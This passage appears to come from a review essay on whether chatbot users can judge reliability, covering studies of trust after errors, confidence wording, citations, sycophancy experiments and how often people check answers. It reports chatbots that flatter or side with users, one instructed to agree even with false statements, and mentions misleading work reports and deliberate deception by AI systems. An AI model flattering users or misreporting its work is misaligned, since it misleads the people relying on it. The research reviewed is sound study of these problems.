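| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2, large version | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first among the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds but last at 99%. The researchers take this to mean that large models can give people false confidence, which matters most where mistakes have serious consequences.

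GPT-4's last place at a threshold of 99% shows only that its individual failures were slightly harder to foresee, not that it would cause more failures in use. At that threshold, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average doubt people would have had about the questions a model failed. That doubt was a little under 40% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, meaning people would have expected a right answer to those questions with a bit over 60% confidence. The two models differ by about one percentage point, based on 500 sampled pairs and estimated beliefs. The score is also scaled in a way that ignores GPT-4's lower failure rate. The example of models A and B shows how a better model could do worse, but this experiment did not observe anyone using a model and ending up with more errors.

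### Human difficulty as a yardstick

Few people would have predicted some of the failures in the data. The large Llama-2 model correctly calculated an economic quantity from income and spending figures, and participants who saw such an answer became more confident that the model could solve a plain arithmetic problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of three football players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed in an almost identical one.

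Vafa and colleagues also checked whether people are better at predicting other people than at predicting language models. In a smaller survey, they used only school chemistry questions and short logic puzzles, and told participants that each answer came from either a human or an AI system, without saying which. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, or confident that it would be wrong, their prediction was correct more often if a human had given the answer. The human answers came from just 15 people, so this is only a hint that our habits of generalising fit people better than models.

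In *Human Learning about AI* (2025), economists Raphaël Raux and Bnaya Dreyfuss found that people give a lower estimate of a system's accuracy after it makes an error on an easy task than after an error on a hard one, according to Anthis, Cha and colleagues in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). He, Shorrer and Xia, in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2026), describe the same line of work as showing that people project a human idea of difficulty onto language models even though it does not apply to them.

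If people think this way, an error on an easy task should also make them less willing to use a system. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 577 US adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. They therefore had no reason to bid more or less than the chance was worth to them.

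The team had registered its predictions before collecting the data.

| Prediction | Result | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| More errors lower the bids | Average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors | Yes |
| Errors on easy tasks lower bids more than errors on hard tasks | 23 against 25 cents, a gap that chance could explain | No |
| This gap is wider when there are several errors | It was not | No |
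| Three easy-task errors lower bids at least as much as five hard-task errors, within a margin of 5 cents | They did | Yes |
| One easy-task error lowers bids at least as much as three hard-task errors, within the same margin | Narrowly missed the required level of certainty | No |

The result does not refute Raux and Dreyfuss, who asked for estimates of accuracy, whereas Anthis and colleagues measured what people would pay. Anthis and colleagues also asked participants before and after the task how much they expected AI to help them, and errors on easy tasks lowered those expectations more than errors on hard ones. People may think worse of a tool that fails at simple things and still be willing to use it.

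Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's use of a tool depends on how clearly they can see the pattern in its failures. A tool that fails only on the simplest diagrams is odd, but people can learn where not to use it. Anthis and colleagues compare it to a calculator, which is nothing like a human but doesn't confuse people. If they are right, errors with no visible pattern should reduce use more than errors on easy tasks do, but nobody in this experiment saw patternless errors.

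Participants also adjusted their bids only slightly to the tool's record. Someone who cared only about average winnings and expected the tool to keep succeeding as often as in the demonstration would have bid 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. The actual averages differed by 6 cents. Participants had reason to be cautious because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and some of the new diagrams were complex, but this explains the low bids better than the small difference between them.

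### One general ability

Someone who expects a chatbot that is good at one subject to be good at others will trust it more on mathematics after it answers a history question well. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested for this expectation in a trivia game. The 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 questions, with four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Half had a human partner and half had an AI partner, and the researchers matched the two kinds of partner for accuracy on each topic. After each set, participants estimated their own score and their partner's. Two-thirds of them learned the true scores after each set.

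Participants who never saw the true scores expected a human partner to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 and an AI partner by 3.0. Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the gap between someone's ability and the difficulty of the questions. They used it to model the abilities that participants seemed to attribute to their partners. A model with a separate ability for each of the four topics fitted the estimates better than one with a single ability, so participants did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected the four abilities to be much more strongly correlated in an AI than in a human.

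Participants with a weak AI partner lowered their expectations of it on all four topics after the first round. Their first guesses on mathematics and video games had already been too low on average, so a bad result in one subject made their expectations less accurate in others.

The experiment may exaggerate how wrong this expectation is. To match the human partners, the researchers chose language models separately for each topic, so the "AI system" a participant judged may not have been a single model. A single model's abilities might be more closely correlated across topics than this partner's were. Still, the human and AI partners performed almost equally well on each topic, and participants interpreted that performance differently depending on whether the partner was labeled human or AI.

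Kelly and colleagues also found that participants who thought they had done badly on a set of trivia questions expected a human partner to have done worse too, but lowered their expectations of an AI partner much less. This complicates the idea that people simply treat AI as human. In trivia, at least, people seem to rely on their own experience of difficulty more when predicting how other people did than when predicting how an AI did.

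### Predicting what a chatbot would choose

Many requests to a chatbot have no right answer. A user who asks how much to give to a charity, or how to divide her savings, wants a choice that suits her. A study by He and colleagues tested how well people predict such choices. In January 2025, the researchers gave 300 US adults nine decisions with small sums at stake, such as how many tokens to bet or to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what a chatbot would choose on average if told to decide on behalf of a human user. The chatbot's choices came from GPT-4o, and a prediction within 10% of its actual average earned ten cents.

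| Decision | People's own average | Their prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Choosing to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number picked when the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average | 51 | 49 | 24 |

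In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. For the bet with a 35% chance, participants expected the chatbot to be bolder than they were, but it was far more cautious.

Participants also expected the chatbot to behave as they personally did. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more. In a tenth decision, which participants only had to predict, those who had been generous in the other giving tasks again expected a more generous chatbot, so they were not just repeating an earlier answer.

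He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices. They projected their own choices onto others about as strongly as the first group had onto the chatbot, but their predictions were much more accurate because the average person chooses much like other people. Projection therefore makes predictions less accurate when the thing being predicted is less like us.

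He and colleagues show mathematically that under such a misperception, improving the system can hurt its user. In a simplified version of their model, suppose a woman must choose an amount, and finding the ideal one would take too much effort. Her loss is the square of the distance between her choice and the ideal. Her default choice gives her an average loss of 1. One chatbot always misses by 2.1 and a better one by 1.9, so their true losses are 4.41 and 3.61, and she should use neither. But if she perceives only half of each miss, she expects losses of about 1.10 and 0.90. She rejects the first chatbot and delegates the decision to the second, which raises her average loss from 1 to 3.61. As with models A and B, the improvement harms her only because it changes what she delegates.

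### Trust over repeated use

Users normally revise their opinion of a system many times, and a confident first guess may matter little if later experience corrects it. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) followed people through 60 questions in a betting game. For each question, participants saw a system's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the outcome. The researchers had invented both the questions and the system, so participants couldn't already know the answers or look them up.

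In the control group, the system was right 70% of the time and usually more confident when it was right. Another group saw ten such questions, then five wrong answers given with high confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. On those 45 questions, they bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They were also less accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones (78% compared with 89%). Five right answers given with low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

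A second experiment varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from chance. Three errors reduced the average bet by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, but seven and nine did not reduce it further. Participants' judgement and their willingness to bet then went separate ways:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
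|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

After five errors, people learned again to tell when the system was right, but they did not go back to betting as much. This caution cost them money, because a correct decision won as much as a wrong one lost, and a person who is right nine times out of ten earns most by betting the full 10 cents every time.

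In a version with both trivia and mathematics questions, confident errors in one subject reduced bets on both, by 0.94 cents in the same subject and 0.53 cents in the other. This fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that people expect a single general ability, though people did distinguish somewhat between the subjects.

The loss of trust was lasting only relative to the length of the game, which took less than seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might soften such reactions. Participants also had to keep going after a bad run, whereas a real user might stop asking and never see later answers that could correct her opinion.

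People's opinions of a chatbot can improve over time when they notice no errors. In the five-day trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in every group rated the chatbot as more competent from session to session and became more willing to act on its suggestions. Their ratings of the appropriateness of its replies did not change. If participants had just been giving higher ratings each day, those ratings would probably have risen too, so they seem to have changed their minds about competence in particular.

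In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) followed 27 users of My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, for four weeks. Users' trust kept changing as they adapted their expectations, learned to phrase requests better and decided when to rely on the chatbot. Fluent conversation kept them engaged, but too much human-like behaviour could reduce trust over time. The findings come from users' own survey responses, which show that people actively manage their trust but cannot show whether their expectations became more accurate.

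### What outlasts the models

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. Llama-2's failure at plain arithmetic and GPT-4's score at a threshold of 99% are results for models from 2023. Users can't infer from GPT-4o's caution in betting how their current chatbot behaves. GPT-4o itself may have behaved differently as a chatbot, because He and colleagues required it to answer immediately without reasoning and gave it no information about the user.

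The results of the betting game and the diagram experiment depend less on any particular model, because the researchers decided when the system would fail. Both experiments show how people react to a record of successes and errors. He and colleagues similarly distinguish between findings that depend on the model and findings about people. Future models might make choices closer to what people expect, which would shrink the average error. But people with different tastes will still make different predictions about the same chatbot, and if each person leans towards their own taste, most of them must be wrong to some degree.

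Findings about people can go out of date too. Kelly and colleagues ran their trivia game in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, when few participants can have had much experience with such systems. Vafa and colleagues expect the human generalization function to change as people become more familiar with language models. Their data cover only what people infer from a single answer, and nobody has yet used them to test how people combine inferences from many answers.

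### Whether practice corrects the errors

The evidence that ordinary use of chatbots makes people better at predicting what they will do is weak. He and colleagues asked participants how much they used AI tools and found no sign that experienced users predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately or projected their own preferences onto it less. The study compared different people at one point in time, so it could have missed gradual improvement in individuals. Ordinary use also rarely shows people what a chatbot would choose in a game about tokens.

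In the diagram experiment, prior exposure to information about AI may have affected how people responded to the tool's failures. Among people who had seen the tool fail on the five easiest tasks, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid 9 cents less than those who did so at least weekly. The more exposed group may already have learned that AI can fail at simple things. But Anthis and colleagues found this only in an exploratory analysis, and reading about AI is not the same as using it.

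Practice with prompt, complete feedback helps up to a point. In the trivia game, participants who learned the true scores adjusted their estimates quickly during the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, after seeing results for nearly 200 answers, they still rated accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate human ones and underestimated how much a partner's results differed from topic to topic. In the betting game, people also got better at judging individual answers when they learned the outcome each time.

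The woman with 200 conversations has had much less feedback than that. She has checked about 20 answers, perhaps four for each kind of task. Checking more recipes will not help her much in deciding whether to extend her trust in them to the health advice. She would have to check the health advice and keep a separate count for it.

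## Whether users can tell honest answers from pleasing ones

Users who can't check everything can still check the answers that look doubtful. This works if those answers are wrong more often than the others, but it fails if people judge an answer mainly by how long, confident or agreeable it is. Several experiments have tested these cues by varying how a chatbot words its replies and asking people how much they trust it.

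### How sure a reply sounds

The probabilities a language model computes give some indication of whether its answer is right. On a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and its chosen option is generally right more often at 90% than at 50%. Chat products don't normally display these probabilities, so users can judge only by the wording of the reply.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compares the probability a model gives its own answer ("model confidence") with a reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is right ("human confidence"). Either kind of confidence can be too high or too low overall, which is poor calibration. It can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is poor discrimination. If a system is right 55% of the time and a reader gives every answer a 55% chance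 of being right, she is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates don't help her decide which answers to check.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands, such as 80% to 90%, and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average difference,

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |confidence − accuracy|,

where n is the number of answers in a band and N the number in all. For discrimination, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The calibration gap is the difference between human and model confidence on the first measure, and the discrimination gap is the difference on the second.

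In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The table shows these results and those for "matched" wording, which came from a second experiment.

| Model | Calibration error: model | Readers, ordinary wording | Readers, matched wording | Discrimination: model | Readers, ordinary wording | Readers, matched wording |
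|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Readers given ordinary explanations were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. On the exam questions, readers also trusted the answers too much overall.

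The study's design probably exaggerates that overconfidence. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the sets contained more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o correctly answered 63% of the chosen trivia questions, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. The harder questions would not have lowered her discrimination score in the same way, because that score doesn't depend on how many answers were right overall.

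In the second experiment, with 179 new participants, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, whatever their actual confidence. The researchers also varied the length of the responses. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model claimed to be. Readers' confidence closely followed this claim. It also rose with length, but the extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

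To estimate what better wording could achieve, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials in which the level of certainty expressed in the explanation matched the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed, as the table shows. However, no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-off points between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-off points they tried, the improvement over ordinary wording was smaller for readers of GPT-3.5's explanations, with a calibration error of 0.20 and a discrimination score of 0.65.

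Matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the exam questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who can look the answer up or ask someone else. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were not reliably better at spotting wrong answers than those who rated it lower.

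The experiment measured accuracy, but it is also relevant to honesty as defined here. If a model gives an answer a 46% chance of being right and then explains it with complete confidence, the reader will overestimate how well founded the answer is. It is debatable whether an internal probability counts as something the system has reason to believe. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two causes for this overconfidence, neither involving an intent to mislead. People who rate answers during training may prefer long, detailed explanations, or a model that has already given an answer may continue with text that fits it.

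### References that nobody opens

Many chatbots now supply citations, which seem to give readers a way to check an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are unrelated to the answer. On a website built for the study, 303 people each asked ten questions on any subject they liked. The site passed the questions to ChatGPT, cut long replies to three sentences, and added no citation, one citation or five. Some participants got citations from a web search for the answer, while others got citations picked at random from those for other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number that showed the web address when the participant moved the mouse over it.

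Participants rated their trust in answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 7.7 for answers without a citation, 8.1 for answers with one and 8.2 for answers with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues estimated that a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

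One study concludes that citations raise trust even when they are random, but it found that answers with random citations were rated only about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. Ratings varied by more than two points from answer to answer, and each group contained roughly a thousand answers, so a difference that small could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that random citations did not lower trust compared with having no citations.

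Few participants checked the citations. They moved the mouse over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%, and more than half of the participants never did so. Answers whose citations they checked got lower ratings. This may mean that checking exposed bad citations, or that people checked the answers they already doubted. When they checked random citations, the average rating was 7.55, statistically no different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Yet participants who had just looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next answers less. Some may not have realised that the citation was irrelevant, since they saw only a web address, not the page.

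The study did not record whether the answers were true, so it can't show whether the extra trust was misplaced. But it is relevant to the complaint that chatbots falsely claim that search results support what they have already said. A user who sees numbered references but doesn't open them would not notice this, and might even trust the answer slightly more than if it had no references.

Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted answers to political questions more than other answers. After reading the questions, the researchers suspect that participants often framed them to fit their own views and so got replies they liked. The experiments on sycophancy test more directly how agreement affects trust.

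### Agreement in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a web forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault, choosing only posts where the vote had gone against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

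The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or said they were in the wrong. In another, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot, sending it eight messages. The researchers gave one version of the chatbot hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other version instructions to treat them as the opposite, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The approving version endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do.

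Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on two kinds of trust. Performance trust combined ratings of how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous it was. Moral trust combined ratings of how moral, truthful, considerate and genuine it was, and of its integrity and goodwill. Both used scales from 0 to 7, and the other questions used scales from 1 to 7. The approving version scored higher on everything:

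| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | 6% higher | 8% higher (0.43 points) |
| Moral trust | 6% higher | 9% higher (0.45 points) |
| Quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher (0.46 points) |
| Willingness to use it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher (0.61 points) |

In the live chat, the approving version also made people feel 25% more in the right about the quarrel than the other version did, and made them 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

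The increases in trust are modest and hard to interpret. The study had no neutral version of the chatbot, so the gap may come from approval raising trust, condemnation lowering it, or both. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval, which makes a neutral version difficult to build. The moral trust score also combines truthfulness with qualities such as consideration and goodwill, so someone who found the approving chatbot kinder but no more truthful would still have given it a higher score. The result fits the favourable user reactions to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, but it doesn't prove that people mistake agreement for honesty.

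### Flattery that put people off

An earlier experiment, reported in *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), points the other way. In it, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half could get help from ordinary ChatGPT, and the other half from a version instructed never to contradict or correct the user and always to offer praise and agreement. Participants first gave their own answer, then had to consult the chatbot on the first question and could choose whether to consult it on the other two. Carro counted people as trusting the chatbot if they used it and followed its answer.

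In the ordinary group, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 in the flattered group. On a questionnaire before and after the task, trust rose in the ordinary group and fell in the flattered group, by less than one point on a five-point scale.

Following a chatbot that agrees with whatever a person guesses is a weak sign of trust, because she follows it just by keeping her own guess. Some of the 29 may have consulted it without believing it, as their comments suggest. Carro told half of each group the correct answers along the way. Among the flattered participants who were not told, 16 used and followed the chatbot throughout. Fifteen of them said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

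The study has other weaknesses. Carro excluded another 70 participants, either because they did not follow the instructions or because the flattering chatbot malfunctioned and gave accurate answers instead of agreeing. The comparison therefore leaves out cases where the flattering chatbot corrected someone, which might have kept their trust higher. Many participants also recognised that the chatbot was behaving abnormally, and 38% of the flattered group said they would keep using language models under different conditions, such as with the standard version of ChatGPT.

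Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested agreement and flattery separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. Two versions adapted their position to the participant's opinion, while the other two stayed balanced. Within each pair, one version complimented the participant and the other stayed factual. The adapting, complimentary version would tell a participant worried about safety that her concern was thoughtful and showed she was a responsible consumer. The balanced, factual version would tell her that safety was a central issue in research and that the technology had both benefits and risks.

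When the chatbot changed its position to agree with the user, trust rose if its tone was factual and fell if it paid compliments. Ratings of its authenticity followed the same pattern. Sun and Wang had expected that several friendly signals together might make people suspect a motive. Agreement that can otherwise look like a considered judgement looks like an attempt to please when it comes with compliments. Compliments did not lower trust in general, and they made the chatbot seem more like a social partner, which tended to increase trust.

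### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also included an ordinary chatbot. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. They instructed an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, point out problems in the user's reasoning, hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, and stay respectful. They instructed a mildly sycophantic version to support the user and criticise only gently, and a strongly sycophantic one to agree even at the expense of accuracy.

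The researchers first ran standard tests on the four versions. In one, a simulated user repeatedly argues for a different or wrong answer after the model answers a question. Under this pressure, the objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. In another test, the ordinary version was already quite agreeable, agreeing with users' stated views 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one.

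In the first of two studies with real users, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become the standard. In the second, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, for instance a complaint about a noisy neighbour. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three. They also rated it as less trustworthy than the ordinary version, but not reliably less trustworthy than the two sycophantic versions. The sycophantic versions were rated no better than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

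People changed their opinions at about the same rate with either version, but those who talked to the objective version were more likely to become less confident in their opinion than those who talked to the ordinary one. Another language model rated the final emails, and their quality did not differ detectably between the two groups.

Participants never saw the difference in accuracy, so their ratings don't show that people prefer a less accurate chatbot. The 82% and the 60% come from factual questions in automated tests, while the participants discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree or asked for comments on an email. They had little chance to find out that the objective version would stick to a correct answer under pressure. They could notice that it disagreed readily, and they rated it lower for that. Ordinary users are often in the same position, since they can see that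 a chatbot holds to the facts only when they are wrong, push back and later learn the truth.

### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Subject | Compared with | Trust in the agreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The user's quarrel, real or imagined | A chatbot that condemned the user | Higher |
| Carro | Factual questions | Ordinary ChatGPT | Lower |
| Sun and Wang, factual tone | Self-driving cars | A balanced chatbot in the same tone | Higher |
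| Sun and Wang, complimentary tone | Self-driving cars | A balanced chatbot in the same tone | Lower |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions, emails | Ordinary GPT-5.4-mini | No detectable difference |

The subject of the conversation explains part of this. People who ask when Napoleon died want the date, and a chatbot that repeats their guess doesn't help them. People who talk about a quarrel may want support as well as an opinion on who was right. But Sun and Wang got opposite results on a single subject, so the subject can't be the whole explanation.

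People may turn against flattery only when they can see that it has given them a wrong answer. To test this, Carro told half the participants the correct answers. Flattered participants who learned the answers reported clearly lower trust afterwards, while the fall among those who did not was too small to distinguish from chance. This only weakly supports the explanation, because each of these groups had about 25 people and the test could have missed a real fall in the second. Comments from people who never learned the answers also show that some distrusted the chatbot anyway. They had asked for help because they were unsure, and they doubted the chatbot when it agreed with a guess they had little faith in.

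How obvious the flattery is seems to matter more. When Sun and Wang changed only the tone, the effect of agreement on trust reversed. Carro's chatbot gave extravagant praise, which Carro names as the study's main limitation. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker sign of the same pattern in the imagined quarrels, where they also varied the reply's tone. Approval raised moral trust by about 0.6 of a point less when the tone was warm and human-like than when it was neutral. That difference was barely statistically significant, and tone made no detectable difference to performance trust.

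The studies also conflict less when grouped by what they compared the agreeing chatbot with. Agreement lowered trust or made no difference when the comparison was an ordinary chatbot. It raised trust only when the comparison was a chatbot that condemned the user or kept giving the other side of the argument. This may be because people penalise contradiction more than they reward extra agreement, and ordinary chatbots already contradict them rarely enough to avoid the penalty. The objective version's low ratings also fit this explanation. But it remains a guess, because the four studies used different models, tasks and measures of trust, and none varied all these factors together.

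If it is right, users have some protection against clumsy flattery but little against agreement in a sober tone. Someone who has often caught a chatbot gushing may think she can spot sycophancy, even though she has caught only the obvious cases.

### Noticing flattery and resisting it

Carro's participants noticed that the chatbot was agreeing with them, but those in Cheng and colleagues' live chats often did not. When asked for their impressions, some described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair", or praised its honest assessment. Cheng and colleagues report in their preprint that people mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the approving version as after the disapproving one. So a user calling a chatbot objective is little evidence of whether it simply took her side.

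In the third experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people read approving or disapproving replies to an imagined quarrel. AI wrote all the replies, but some were labelled as coming from another person and others as coming from an AI system. The more objective participants thought the adviser was, the more strongly an approving reply made them feel in the right and the less willing it made them to repair the relationship.

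Participants trusted replies labelled as human more than identical replies labelled as AI, by about 1.1 points for moral trust and 0.6 points for performance trust. But the label did not detectably change how much a reply's approval influenced their view of the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier research also found that labelling AI-written messages did not make them less persuasive.

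A sceptical user is not necessarily a safe one, since a person can report low trust in a chatbot and still leave the conversation more convinced that she was right and her sister was wrong. A notice saying that the chatbot tends to take the user's side might work better than a label that names the author, which doesn't warn users about flattery. Cheng and colleagues suggest cues of this kind for future research.

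### Deliberate deception

These experiments all test how people respond to cues that may or may not accompany a good answer. None tests whether users in ordinary use can detect deliberate deception, in which a system conceals or misstates relevant information it has in order to create a false belief. There seems to be no direct test of this so far.

Some of the set-ups come close. The random citations gave participants false support for an answer, but the researchers' website added them, not the model. Carro's flattering chatbot had instructions to agree even with false statements, so many of its replies were dishonest under the definition used here. Participants often noticed this, but the chatbot did little to hide it. A system that misleads people to succeed at something would have reason to sound measured, admit small doubts and avoid lavish praise. The misleading work reports that Ryan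 Greenblatt received gave no such obvious sign.

For a direct test, researchers would need to know what information the system has, so that they could tell a dishonest reply from a mistaken one. People would have to use the system for their own tasks, without a hint that the study was about deception. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, as they would to judge the OpenAI testers' feeling that a model was off.

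When dishonest replies are rare, most of a user's suspicions can be false alarms even if she detects dishonesty much better than chance. Suppose a user becomes suspicious at 60% of dishonest replies and 20% of honest ones. If one reply in a hundred is dishonest, her suspicions come from dishonest replies in 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.6% of all replies and from honest ones in 0.99 × 0.2 = 19.8%, so only about 3% of her suspicions are correct. She should still check a reply that makes her suspicious, because it is about three times as likely as the average reply to be dishonest. But a year of such suspicions would not show that the system lies, and she would have missed four in ten of the dishonest replies.

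## How a person's own conversations are selected

A user can directly observe only the replies she receives, and these depend largely on her own habits. She chooses what to ask and which answers to check, and after a bad week she may stop using the chatbot. She hears about other people's conversations mostly from those who thought theirs worth posting. The conversations she misses tend to differ from those she sees, so her opinion of the chatbot can be wrong even if she correctly judges every reply she sees.

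### The questions people bring

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper by Chatterji and colleagues, is a well-known count of what people ask a chatbot. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne note in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) that about one in four queries looked for information. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues report in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) that writing dominated ChatGPT's use for work.

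A newer survey, *AI chatbots* (2026) by the security company F-Secure, found similar results among 1,500 people questioned in the United States and Britain in April 2026. Users mostly used chatbots for searching, quick answers and learning. About 40% used them for work, and 34% asked for personal advice on health, money or relationships.

Faults are hard to notice in many ordinary requests. A letter has no single correct version, so the person who asked for it will rarely consider it a failure. A quick factual answer can be wrong, but the user usually has to look it up to find out. Most people rarely give a chatbot the long, hard tasks on which Greenblatt saw misleading reports. Someone who concludes from an ordinary mix of requests that a chatbot is reliable in general will probably overestimate it, because she has given it few of the tasks on which she would have seen it fail.

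The mix of tasks people bring to an AI system also changes. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai in February, down from 24% in November. People were spreading their requests over more kinds of task, so a user's conversations from the autumn may cover less of what she asks in spring.

Users also learn to avoid requests that a system handles badly. Suppose a system writes a good letter 95% of the time but reads a train timetable correctly only 40% of the time (invented figures). In January, a user asks for equal numbers of both and is satisfied with 67.5% of the replies. By summer she has stopped asking about timetables, and 95% of the replies satisfy her. She may conclude that the system has improved, even though only her requests have changed. The commenter who avoids questions that might trap a model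 into a falsehood gets fewer false answers for the same reason.

In F-Secure's survey, about a third of users said they used chatbots only for certain kinds of task or for simple, low-stakes ones. Choosing tasks this way misleads them only when they try something new or tell a friend with different needs that the chatbot is reliable.

### Answers nobody checks

In May 2025, Kelley and colleagues, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 US adults, and 70% said chatbots make mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers also asked an open question about whether people check the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always do.

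F-Secure found somewhat less checking, with 30% of surveyed users saying they check answers regularly, 35% only sometimes, and 36% rarely or never. The two surveys worded the question differently and took place almost a year apart, so the gap isn't evidence that people now check less. Both also rely on self-reports. When Ding and colleagues recorded behaviour, participants moved the mouse over the citations for only about one answer in ten.

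Yazan and colleagues also recorded behaviour. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. By design, each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The right answer was a tigress in Nepal and India, and the wrong one was a mosquito. Participants could click a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

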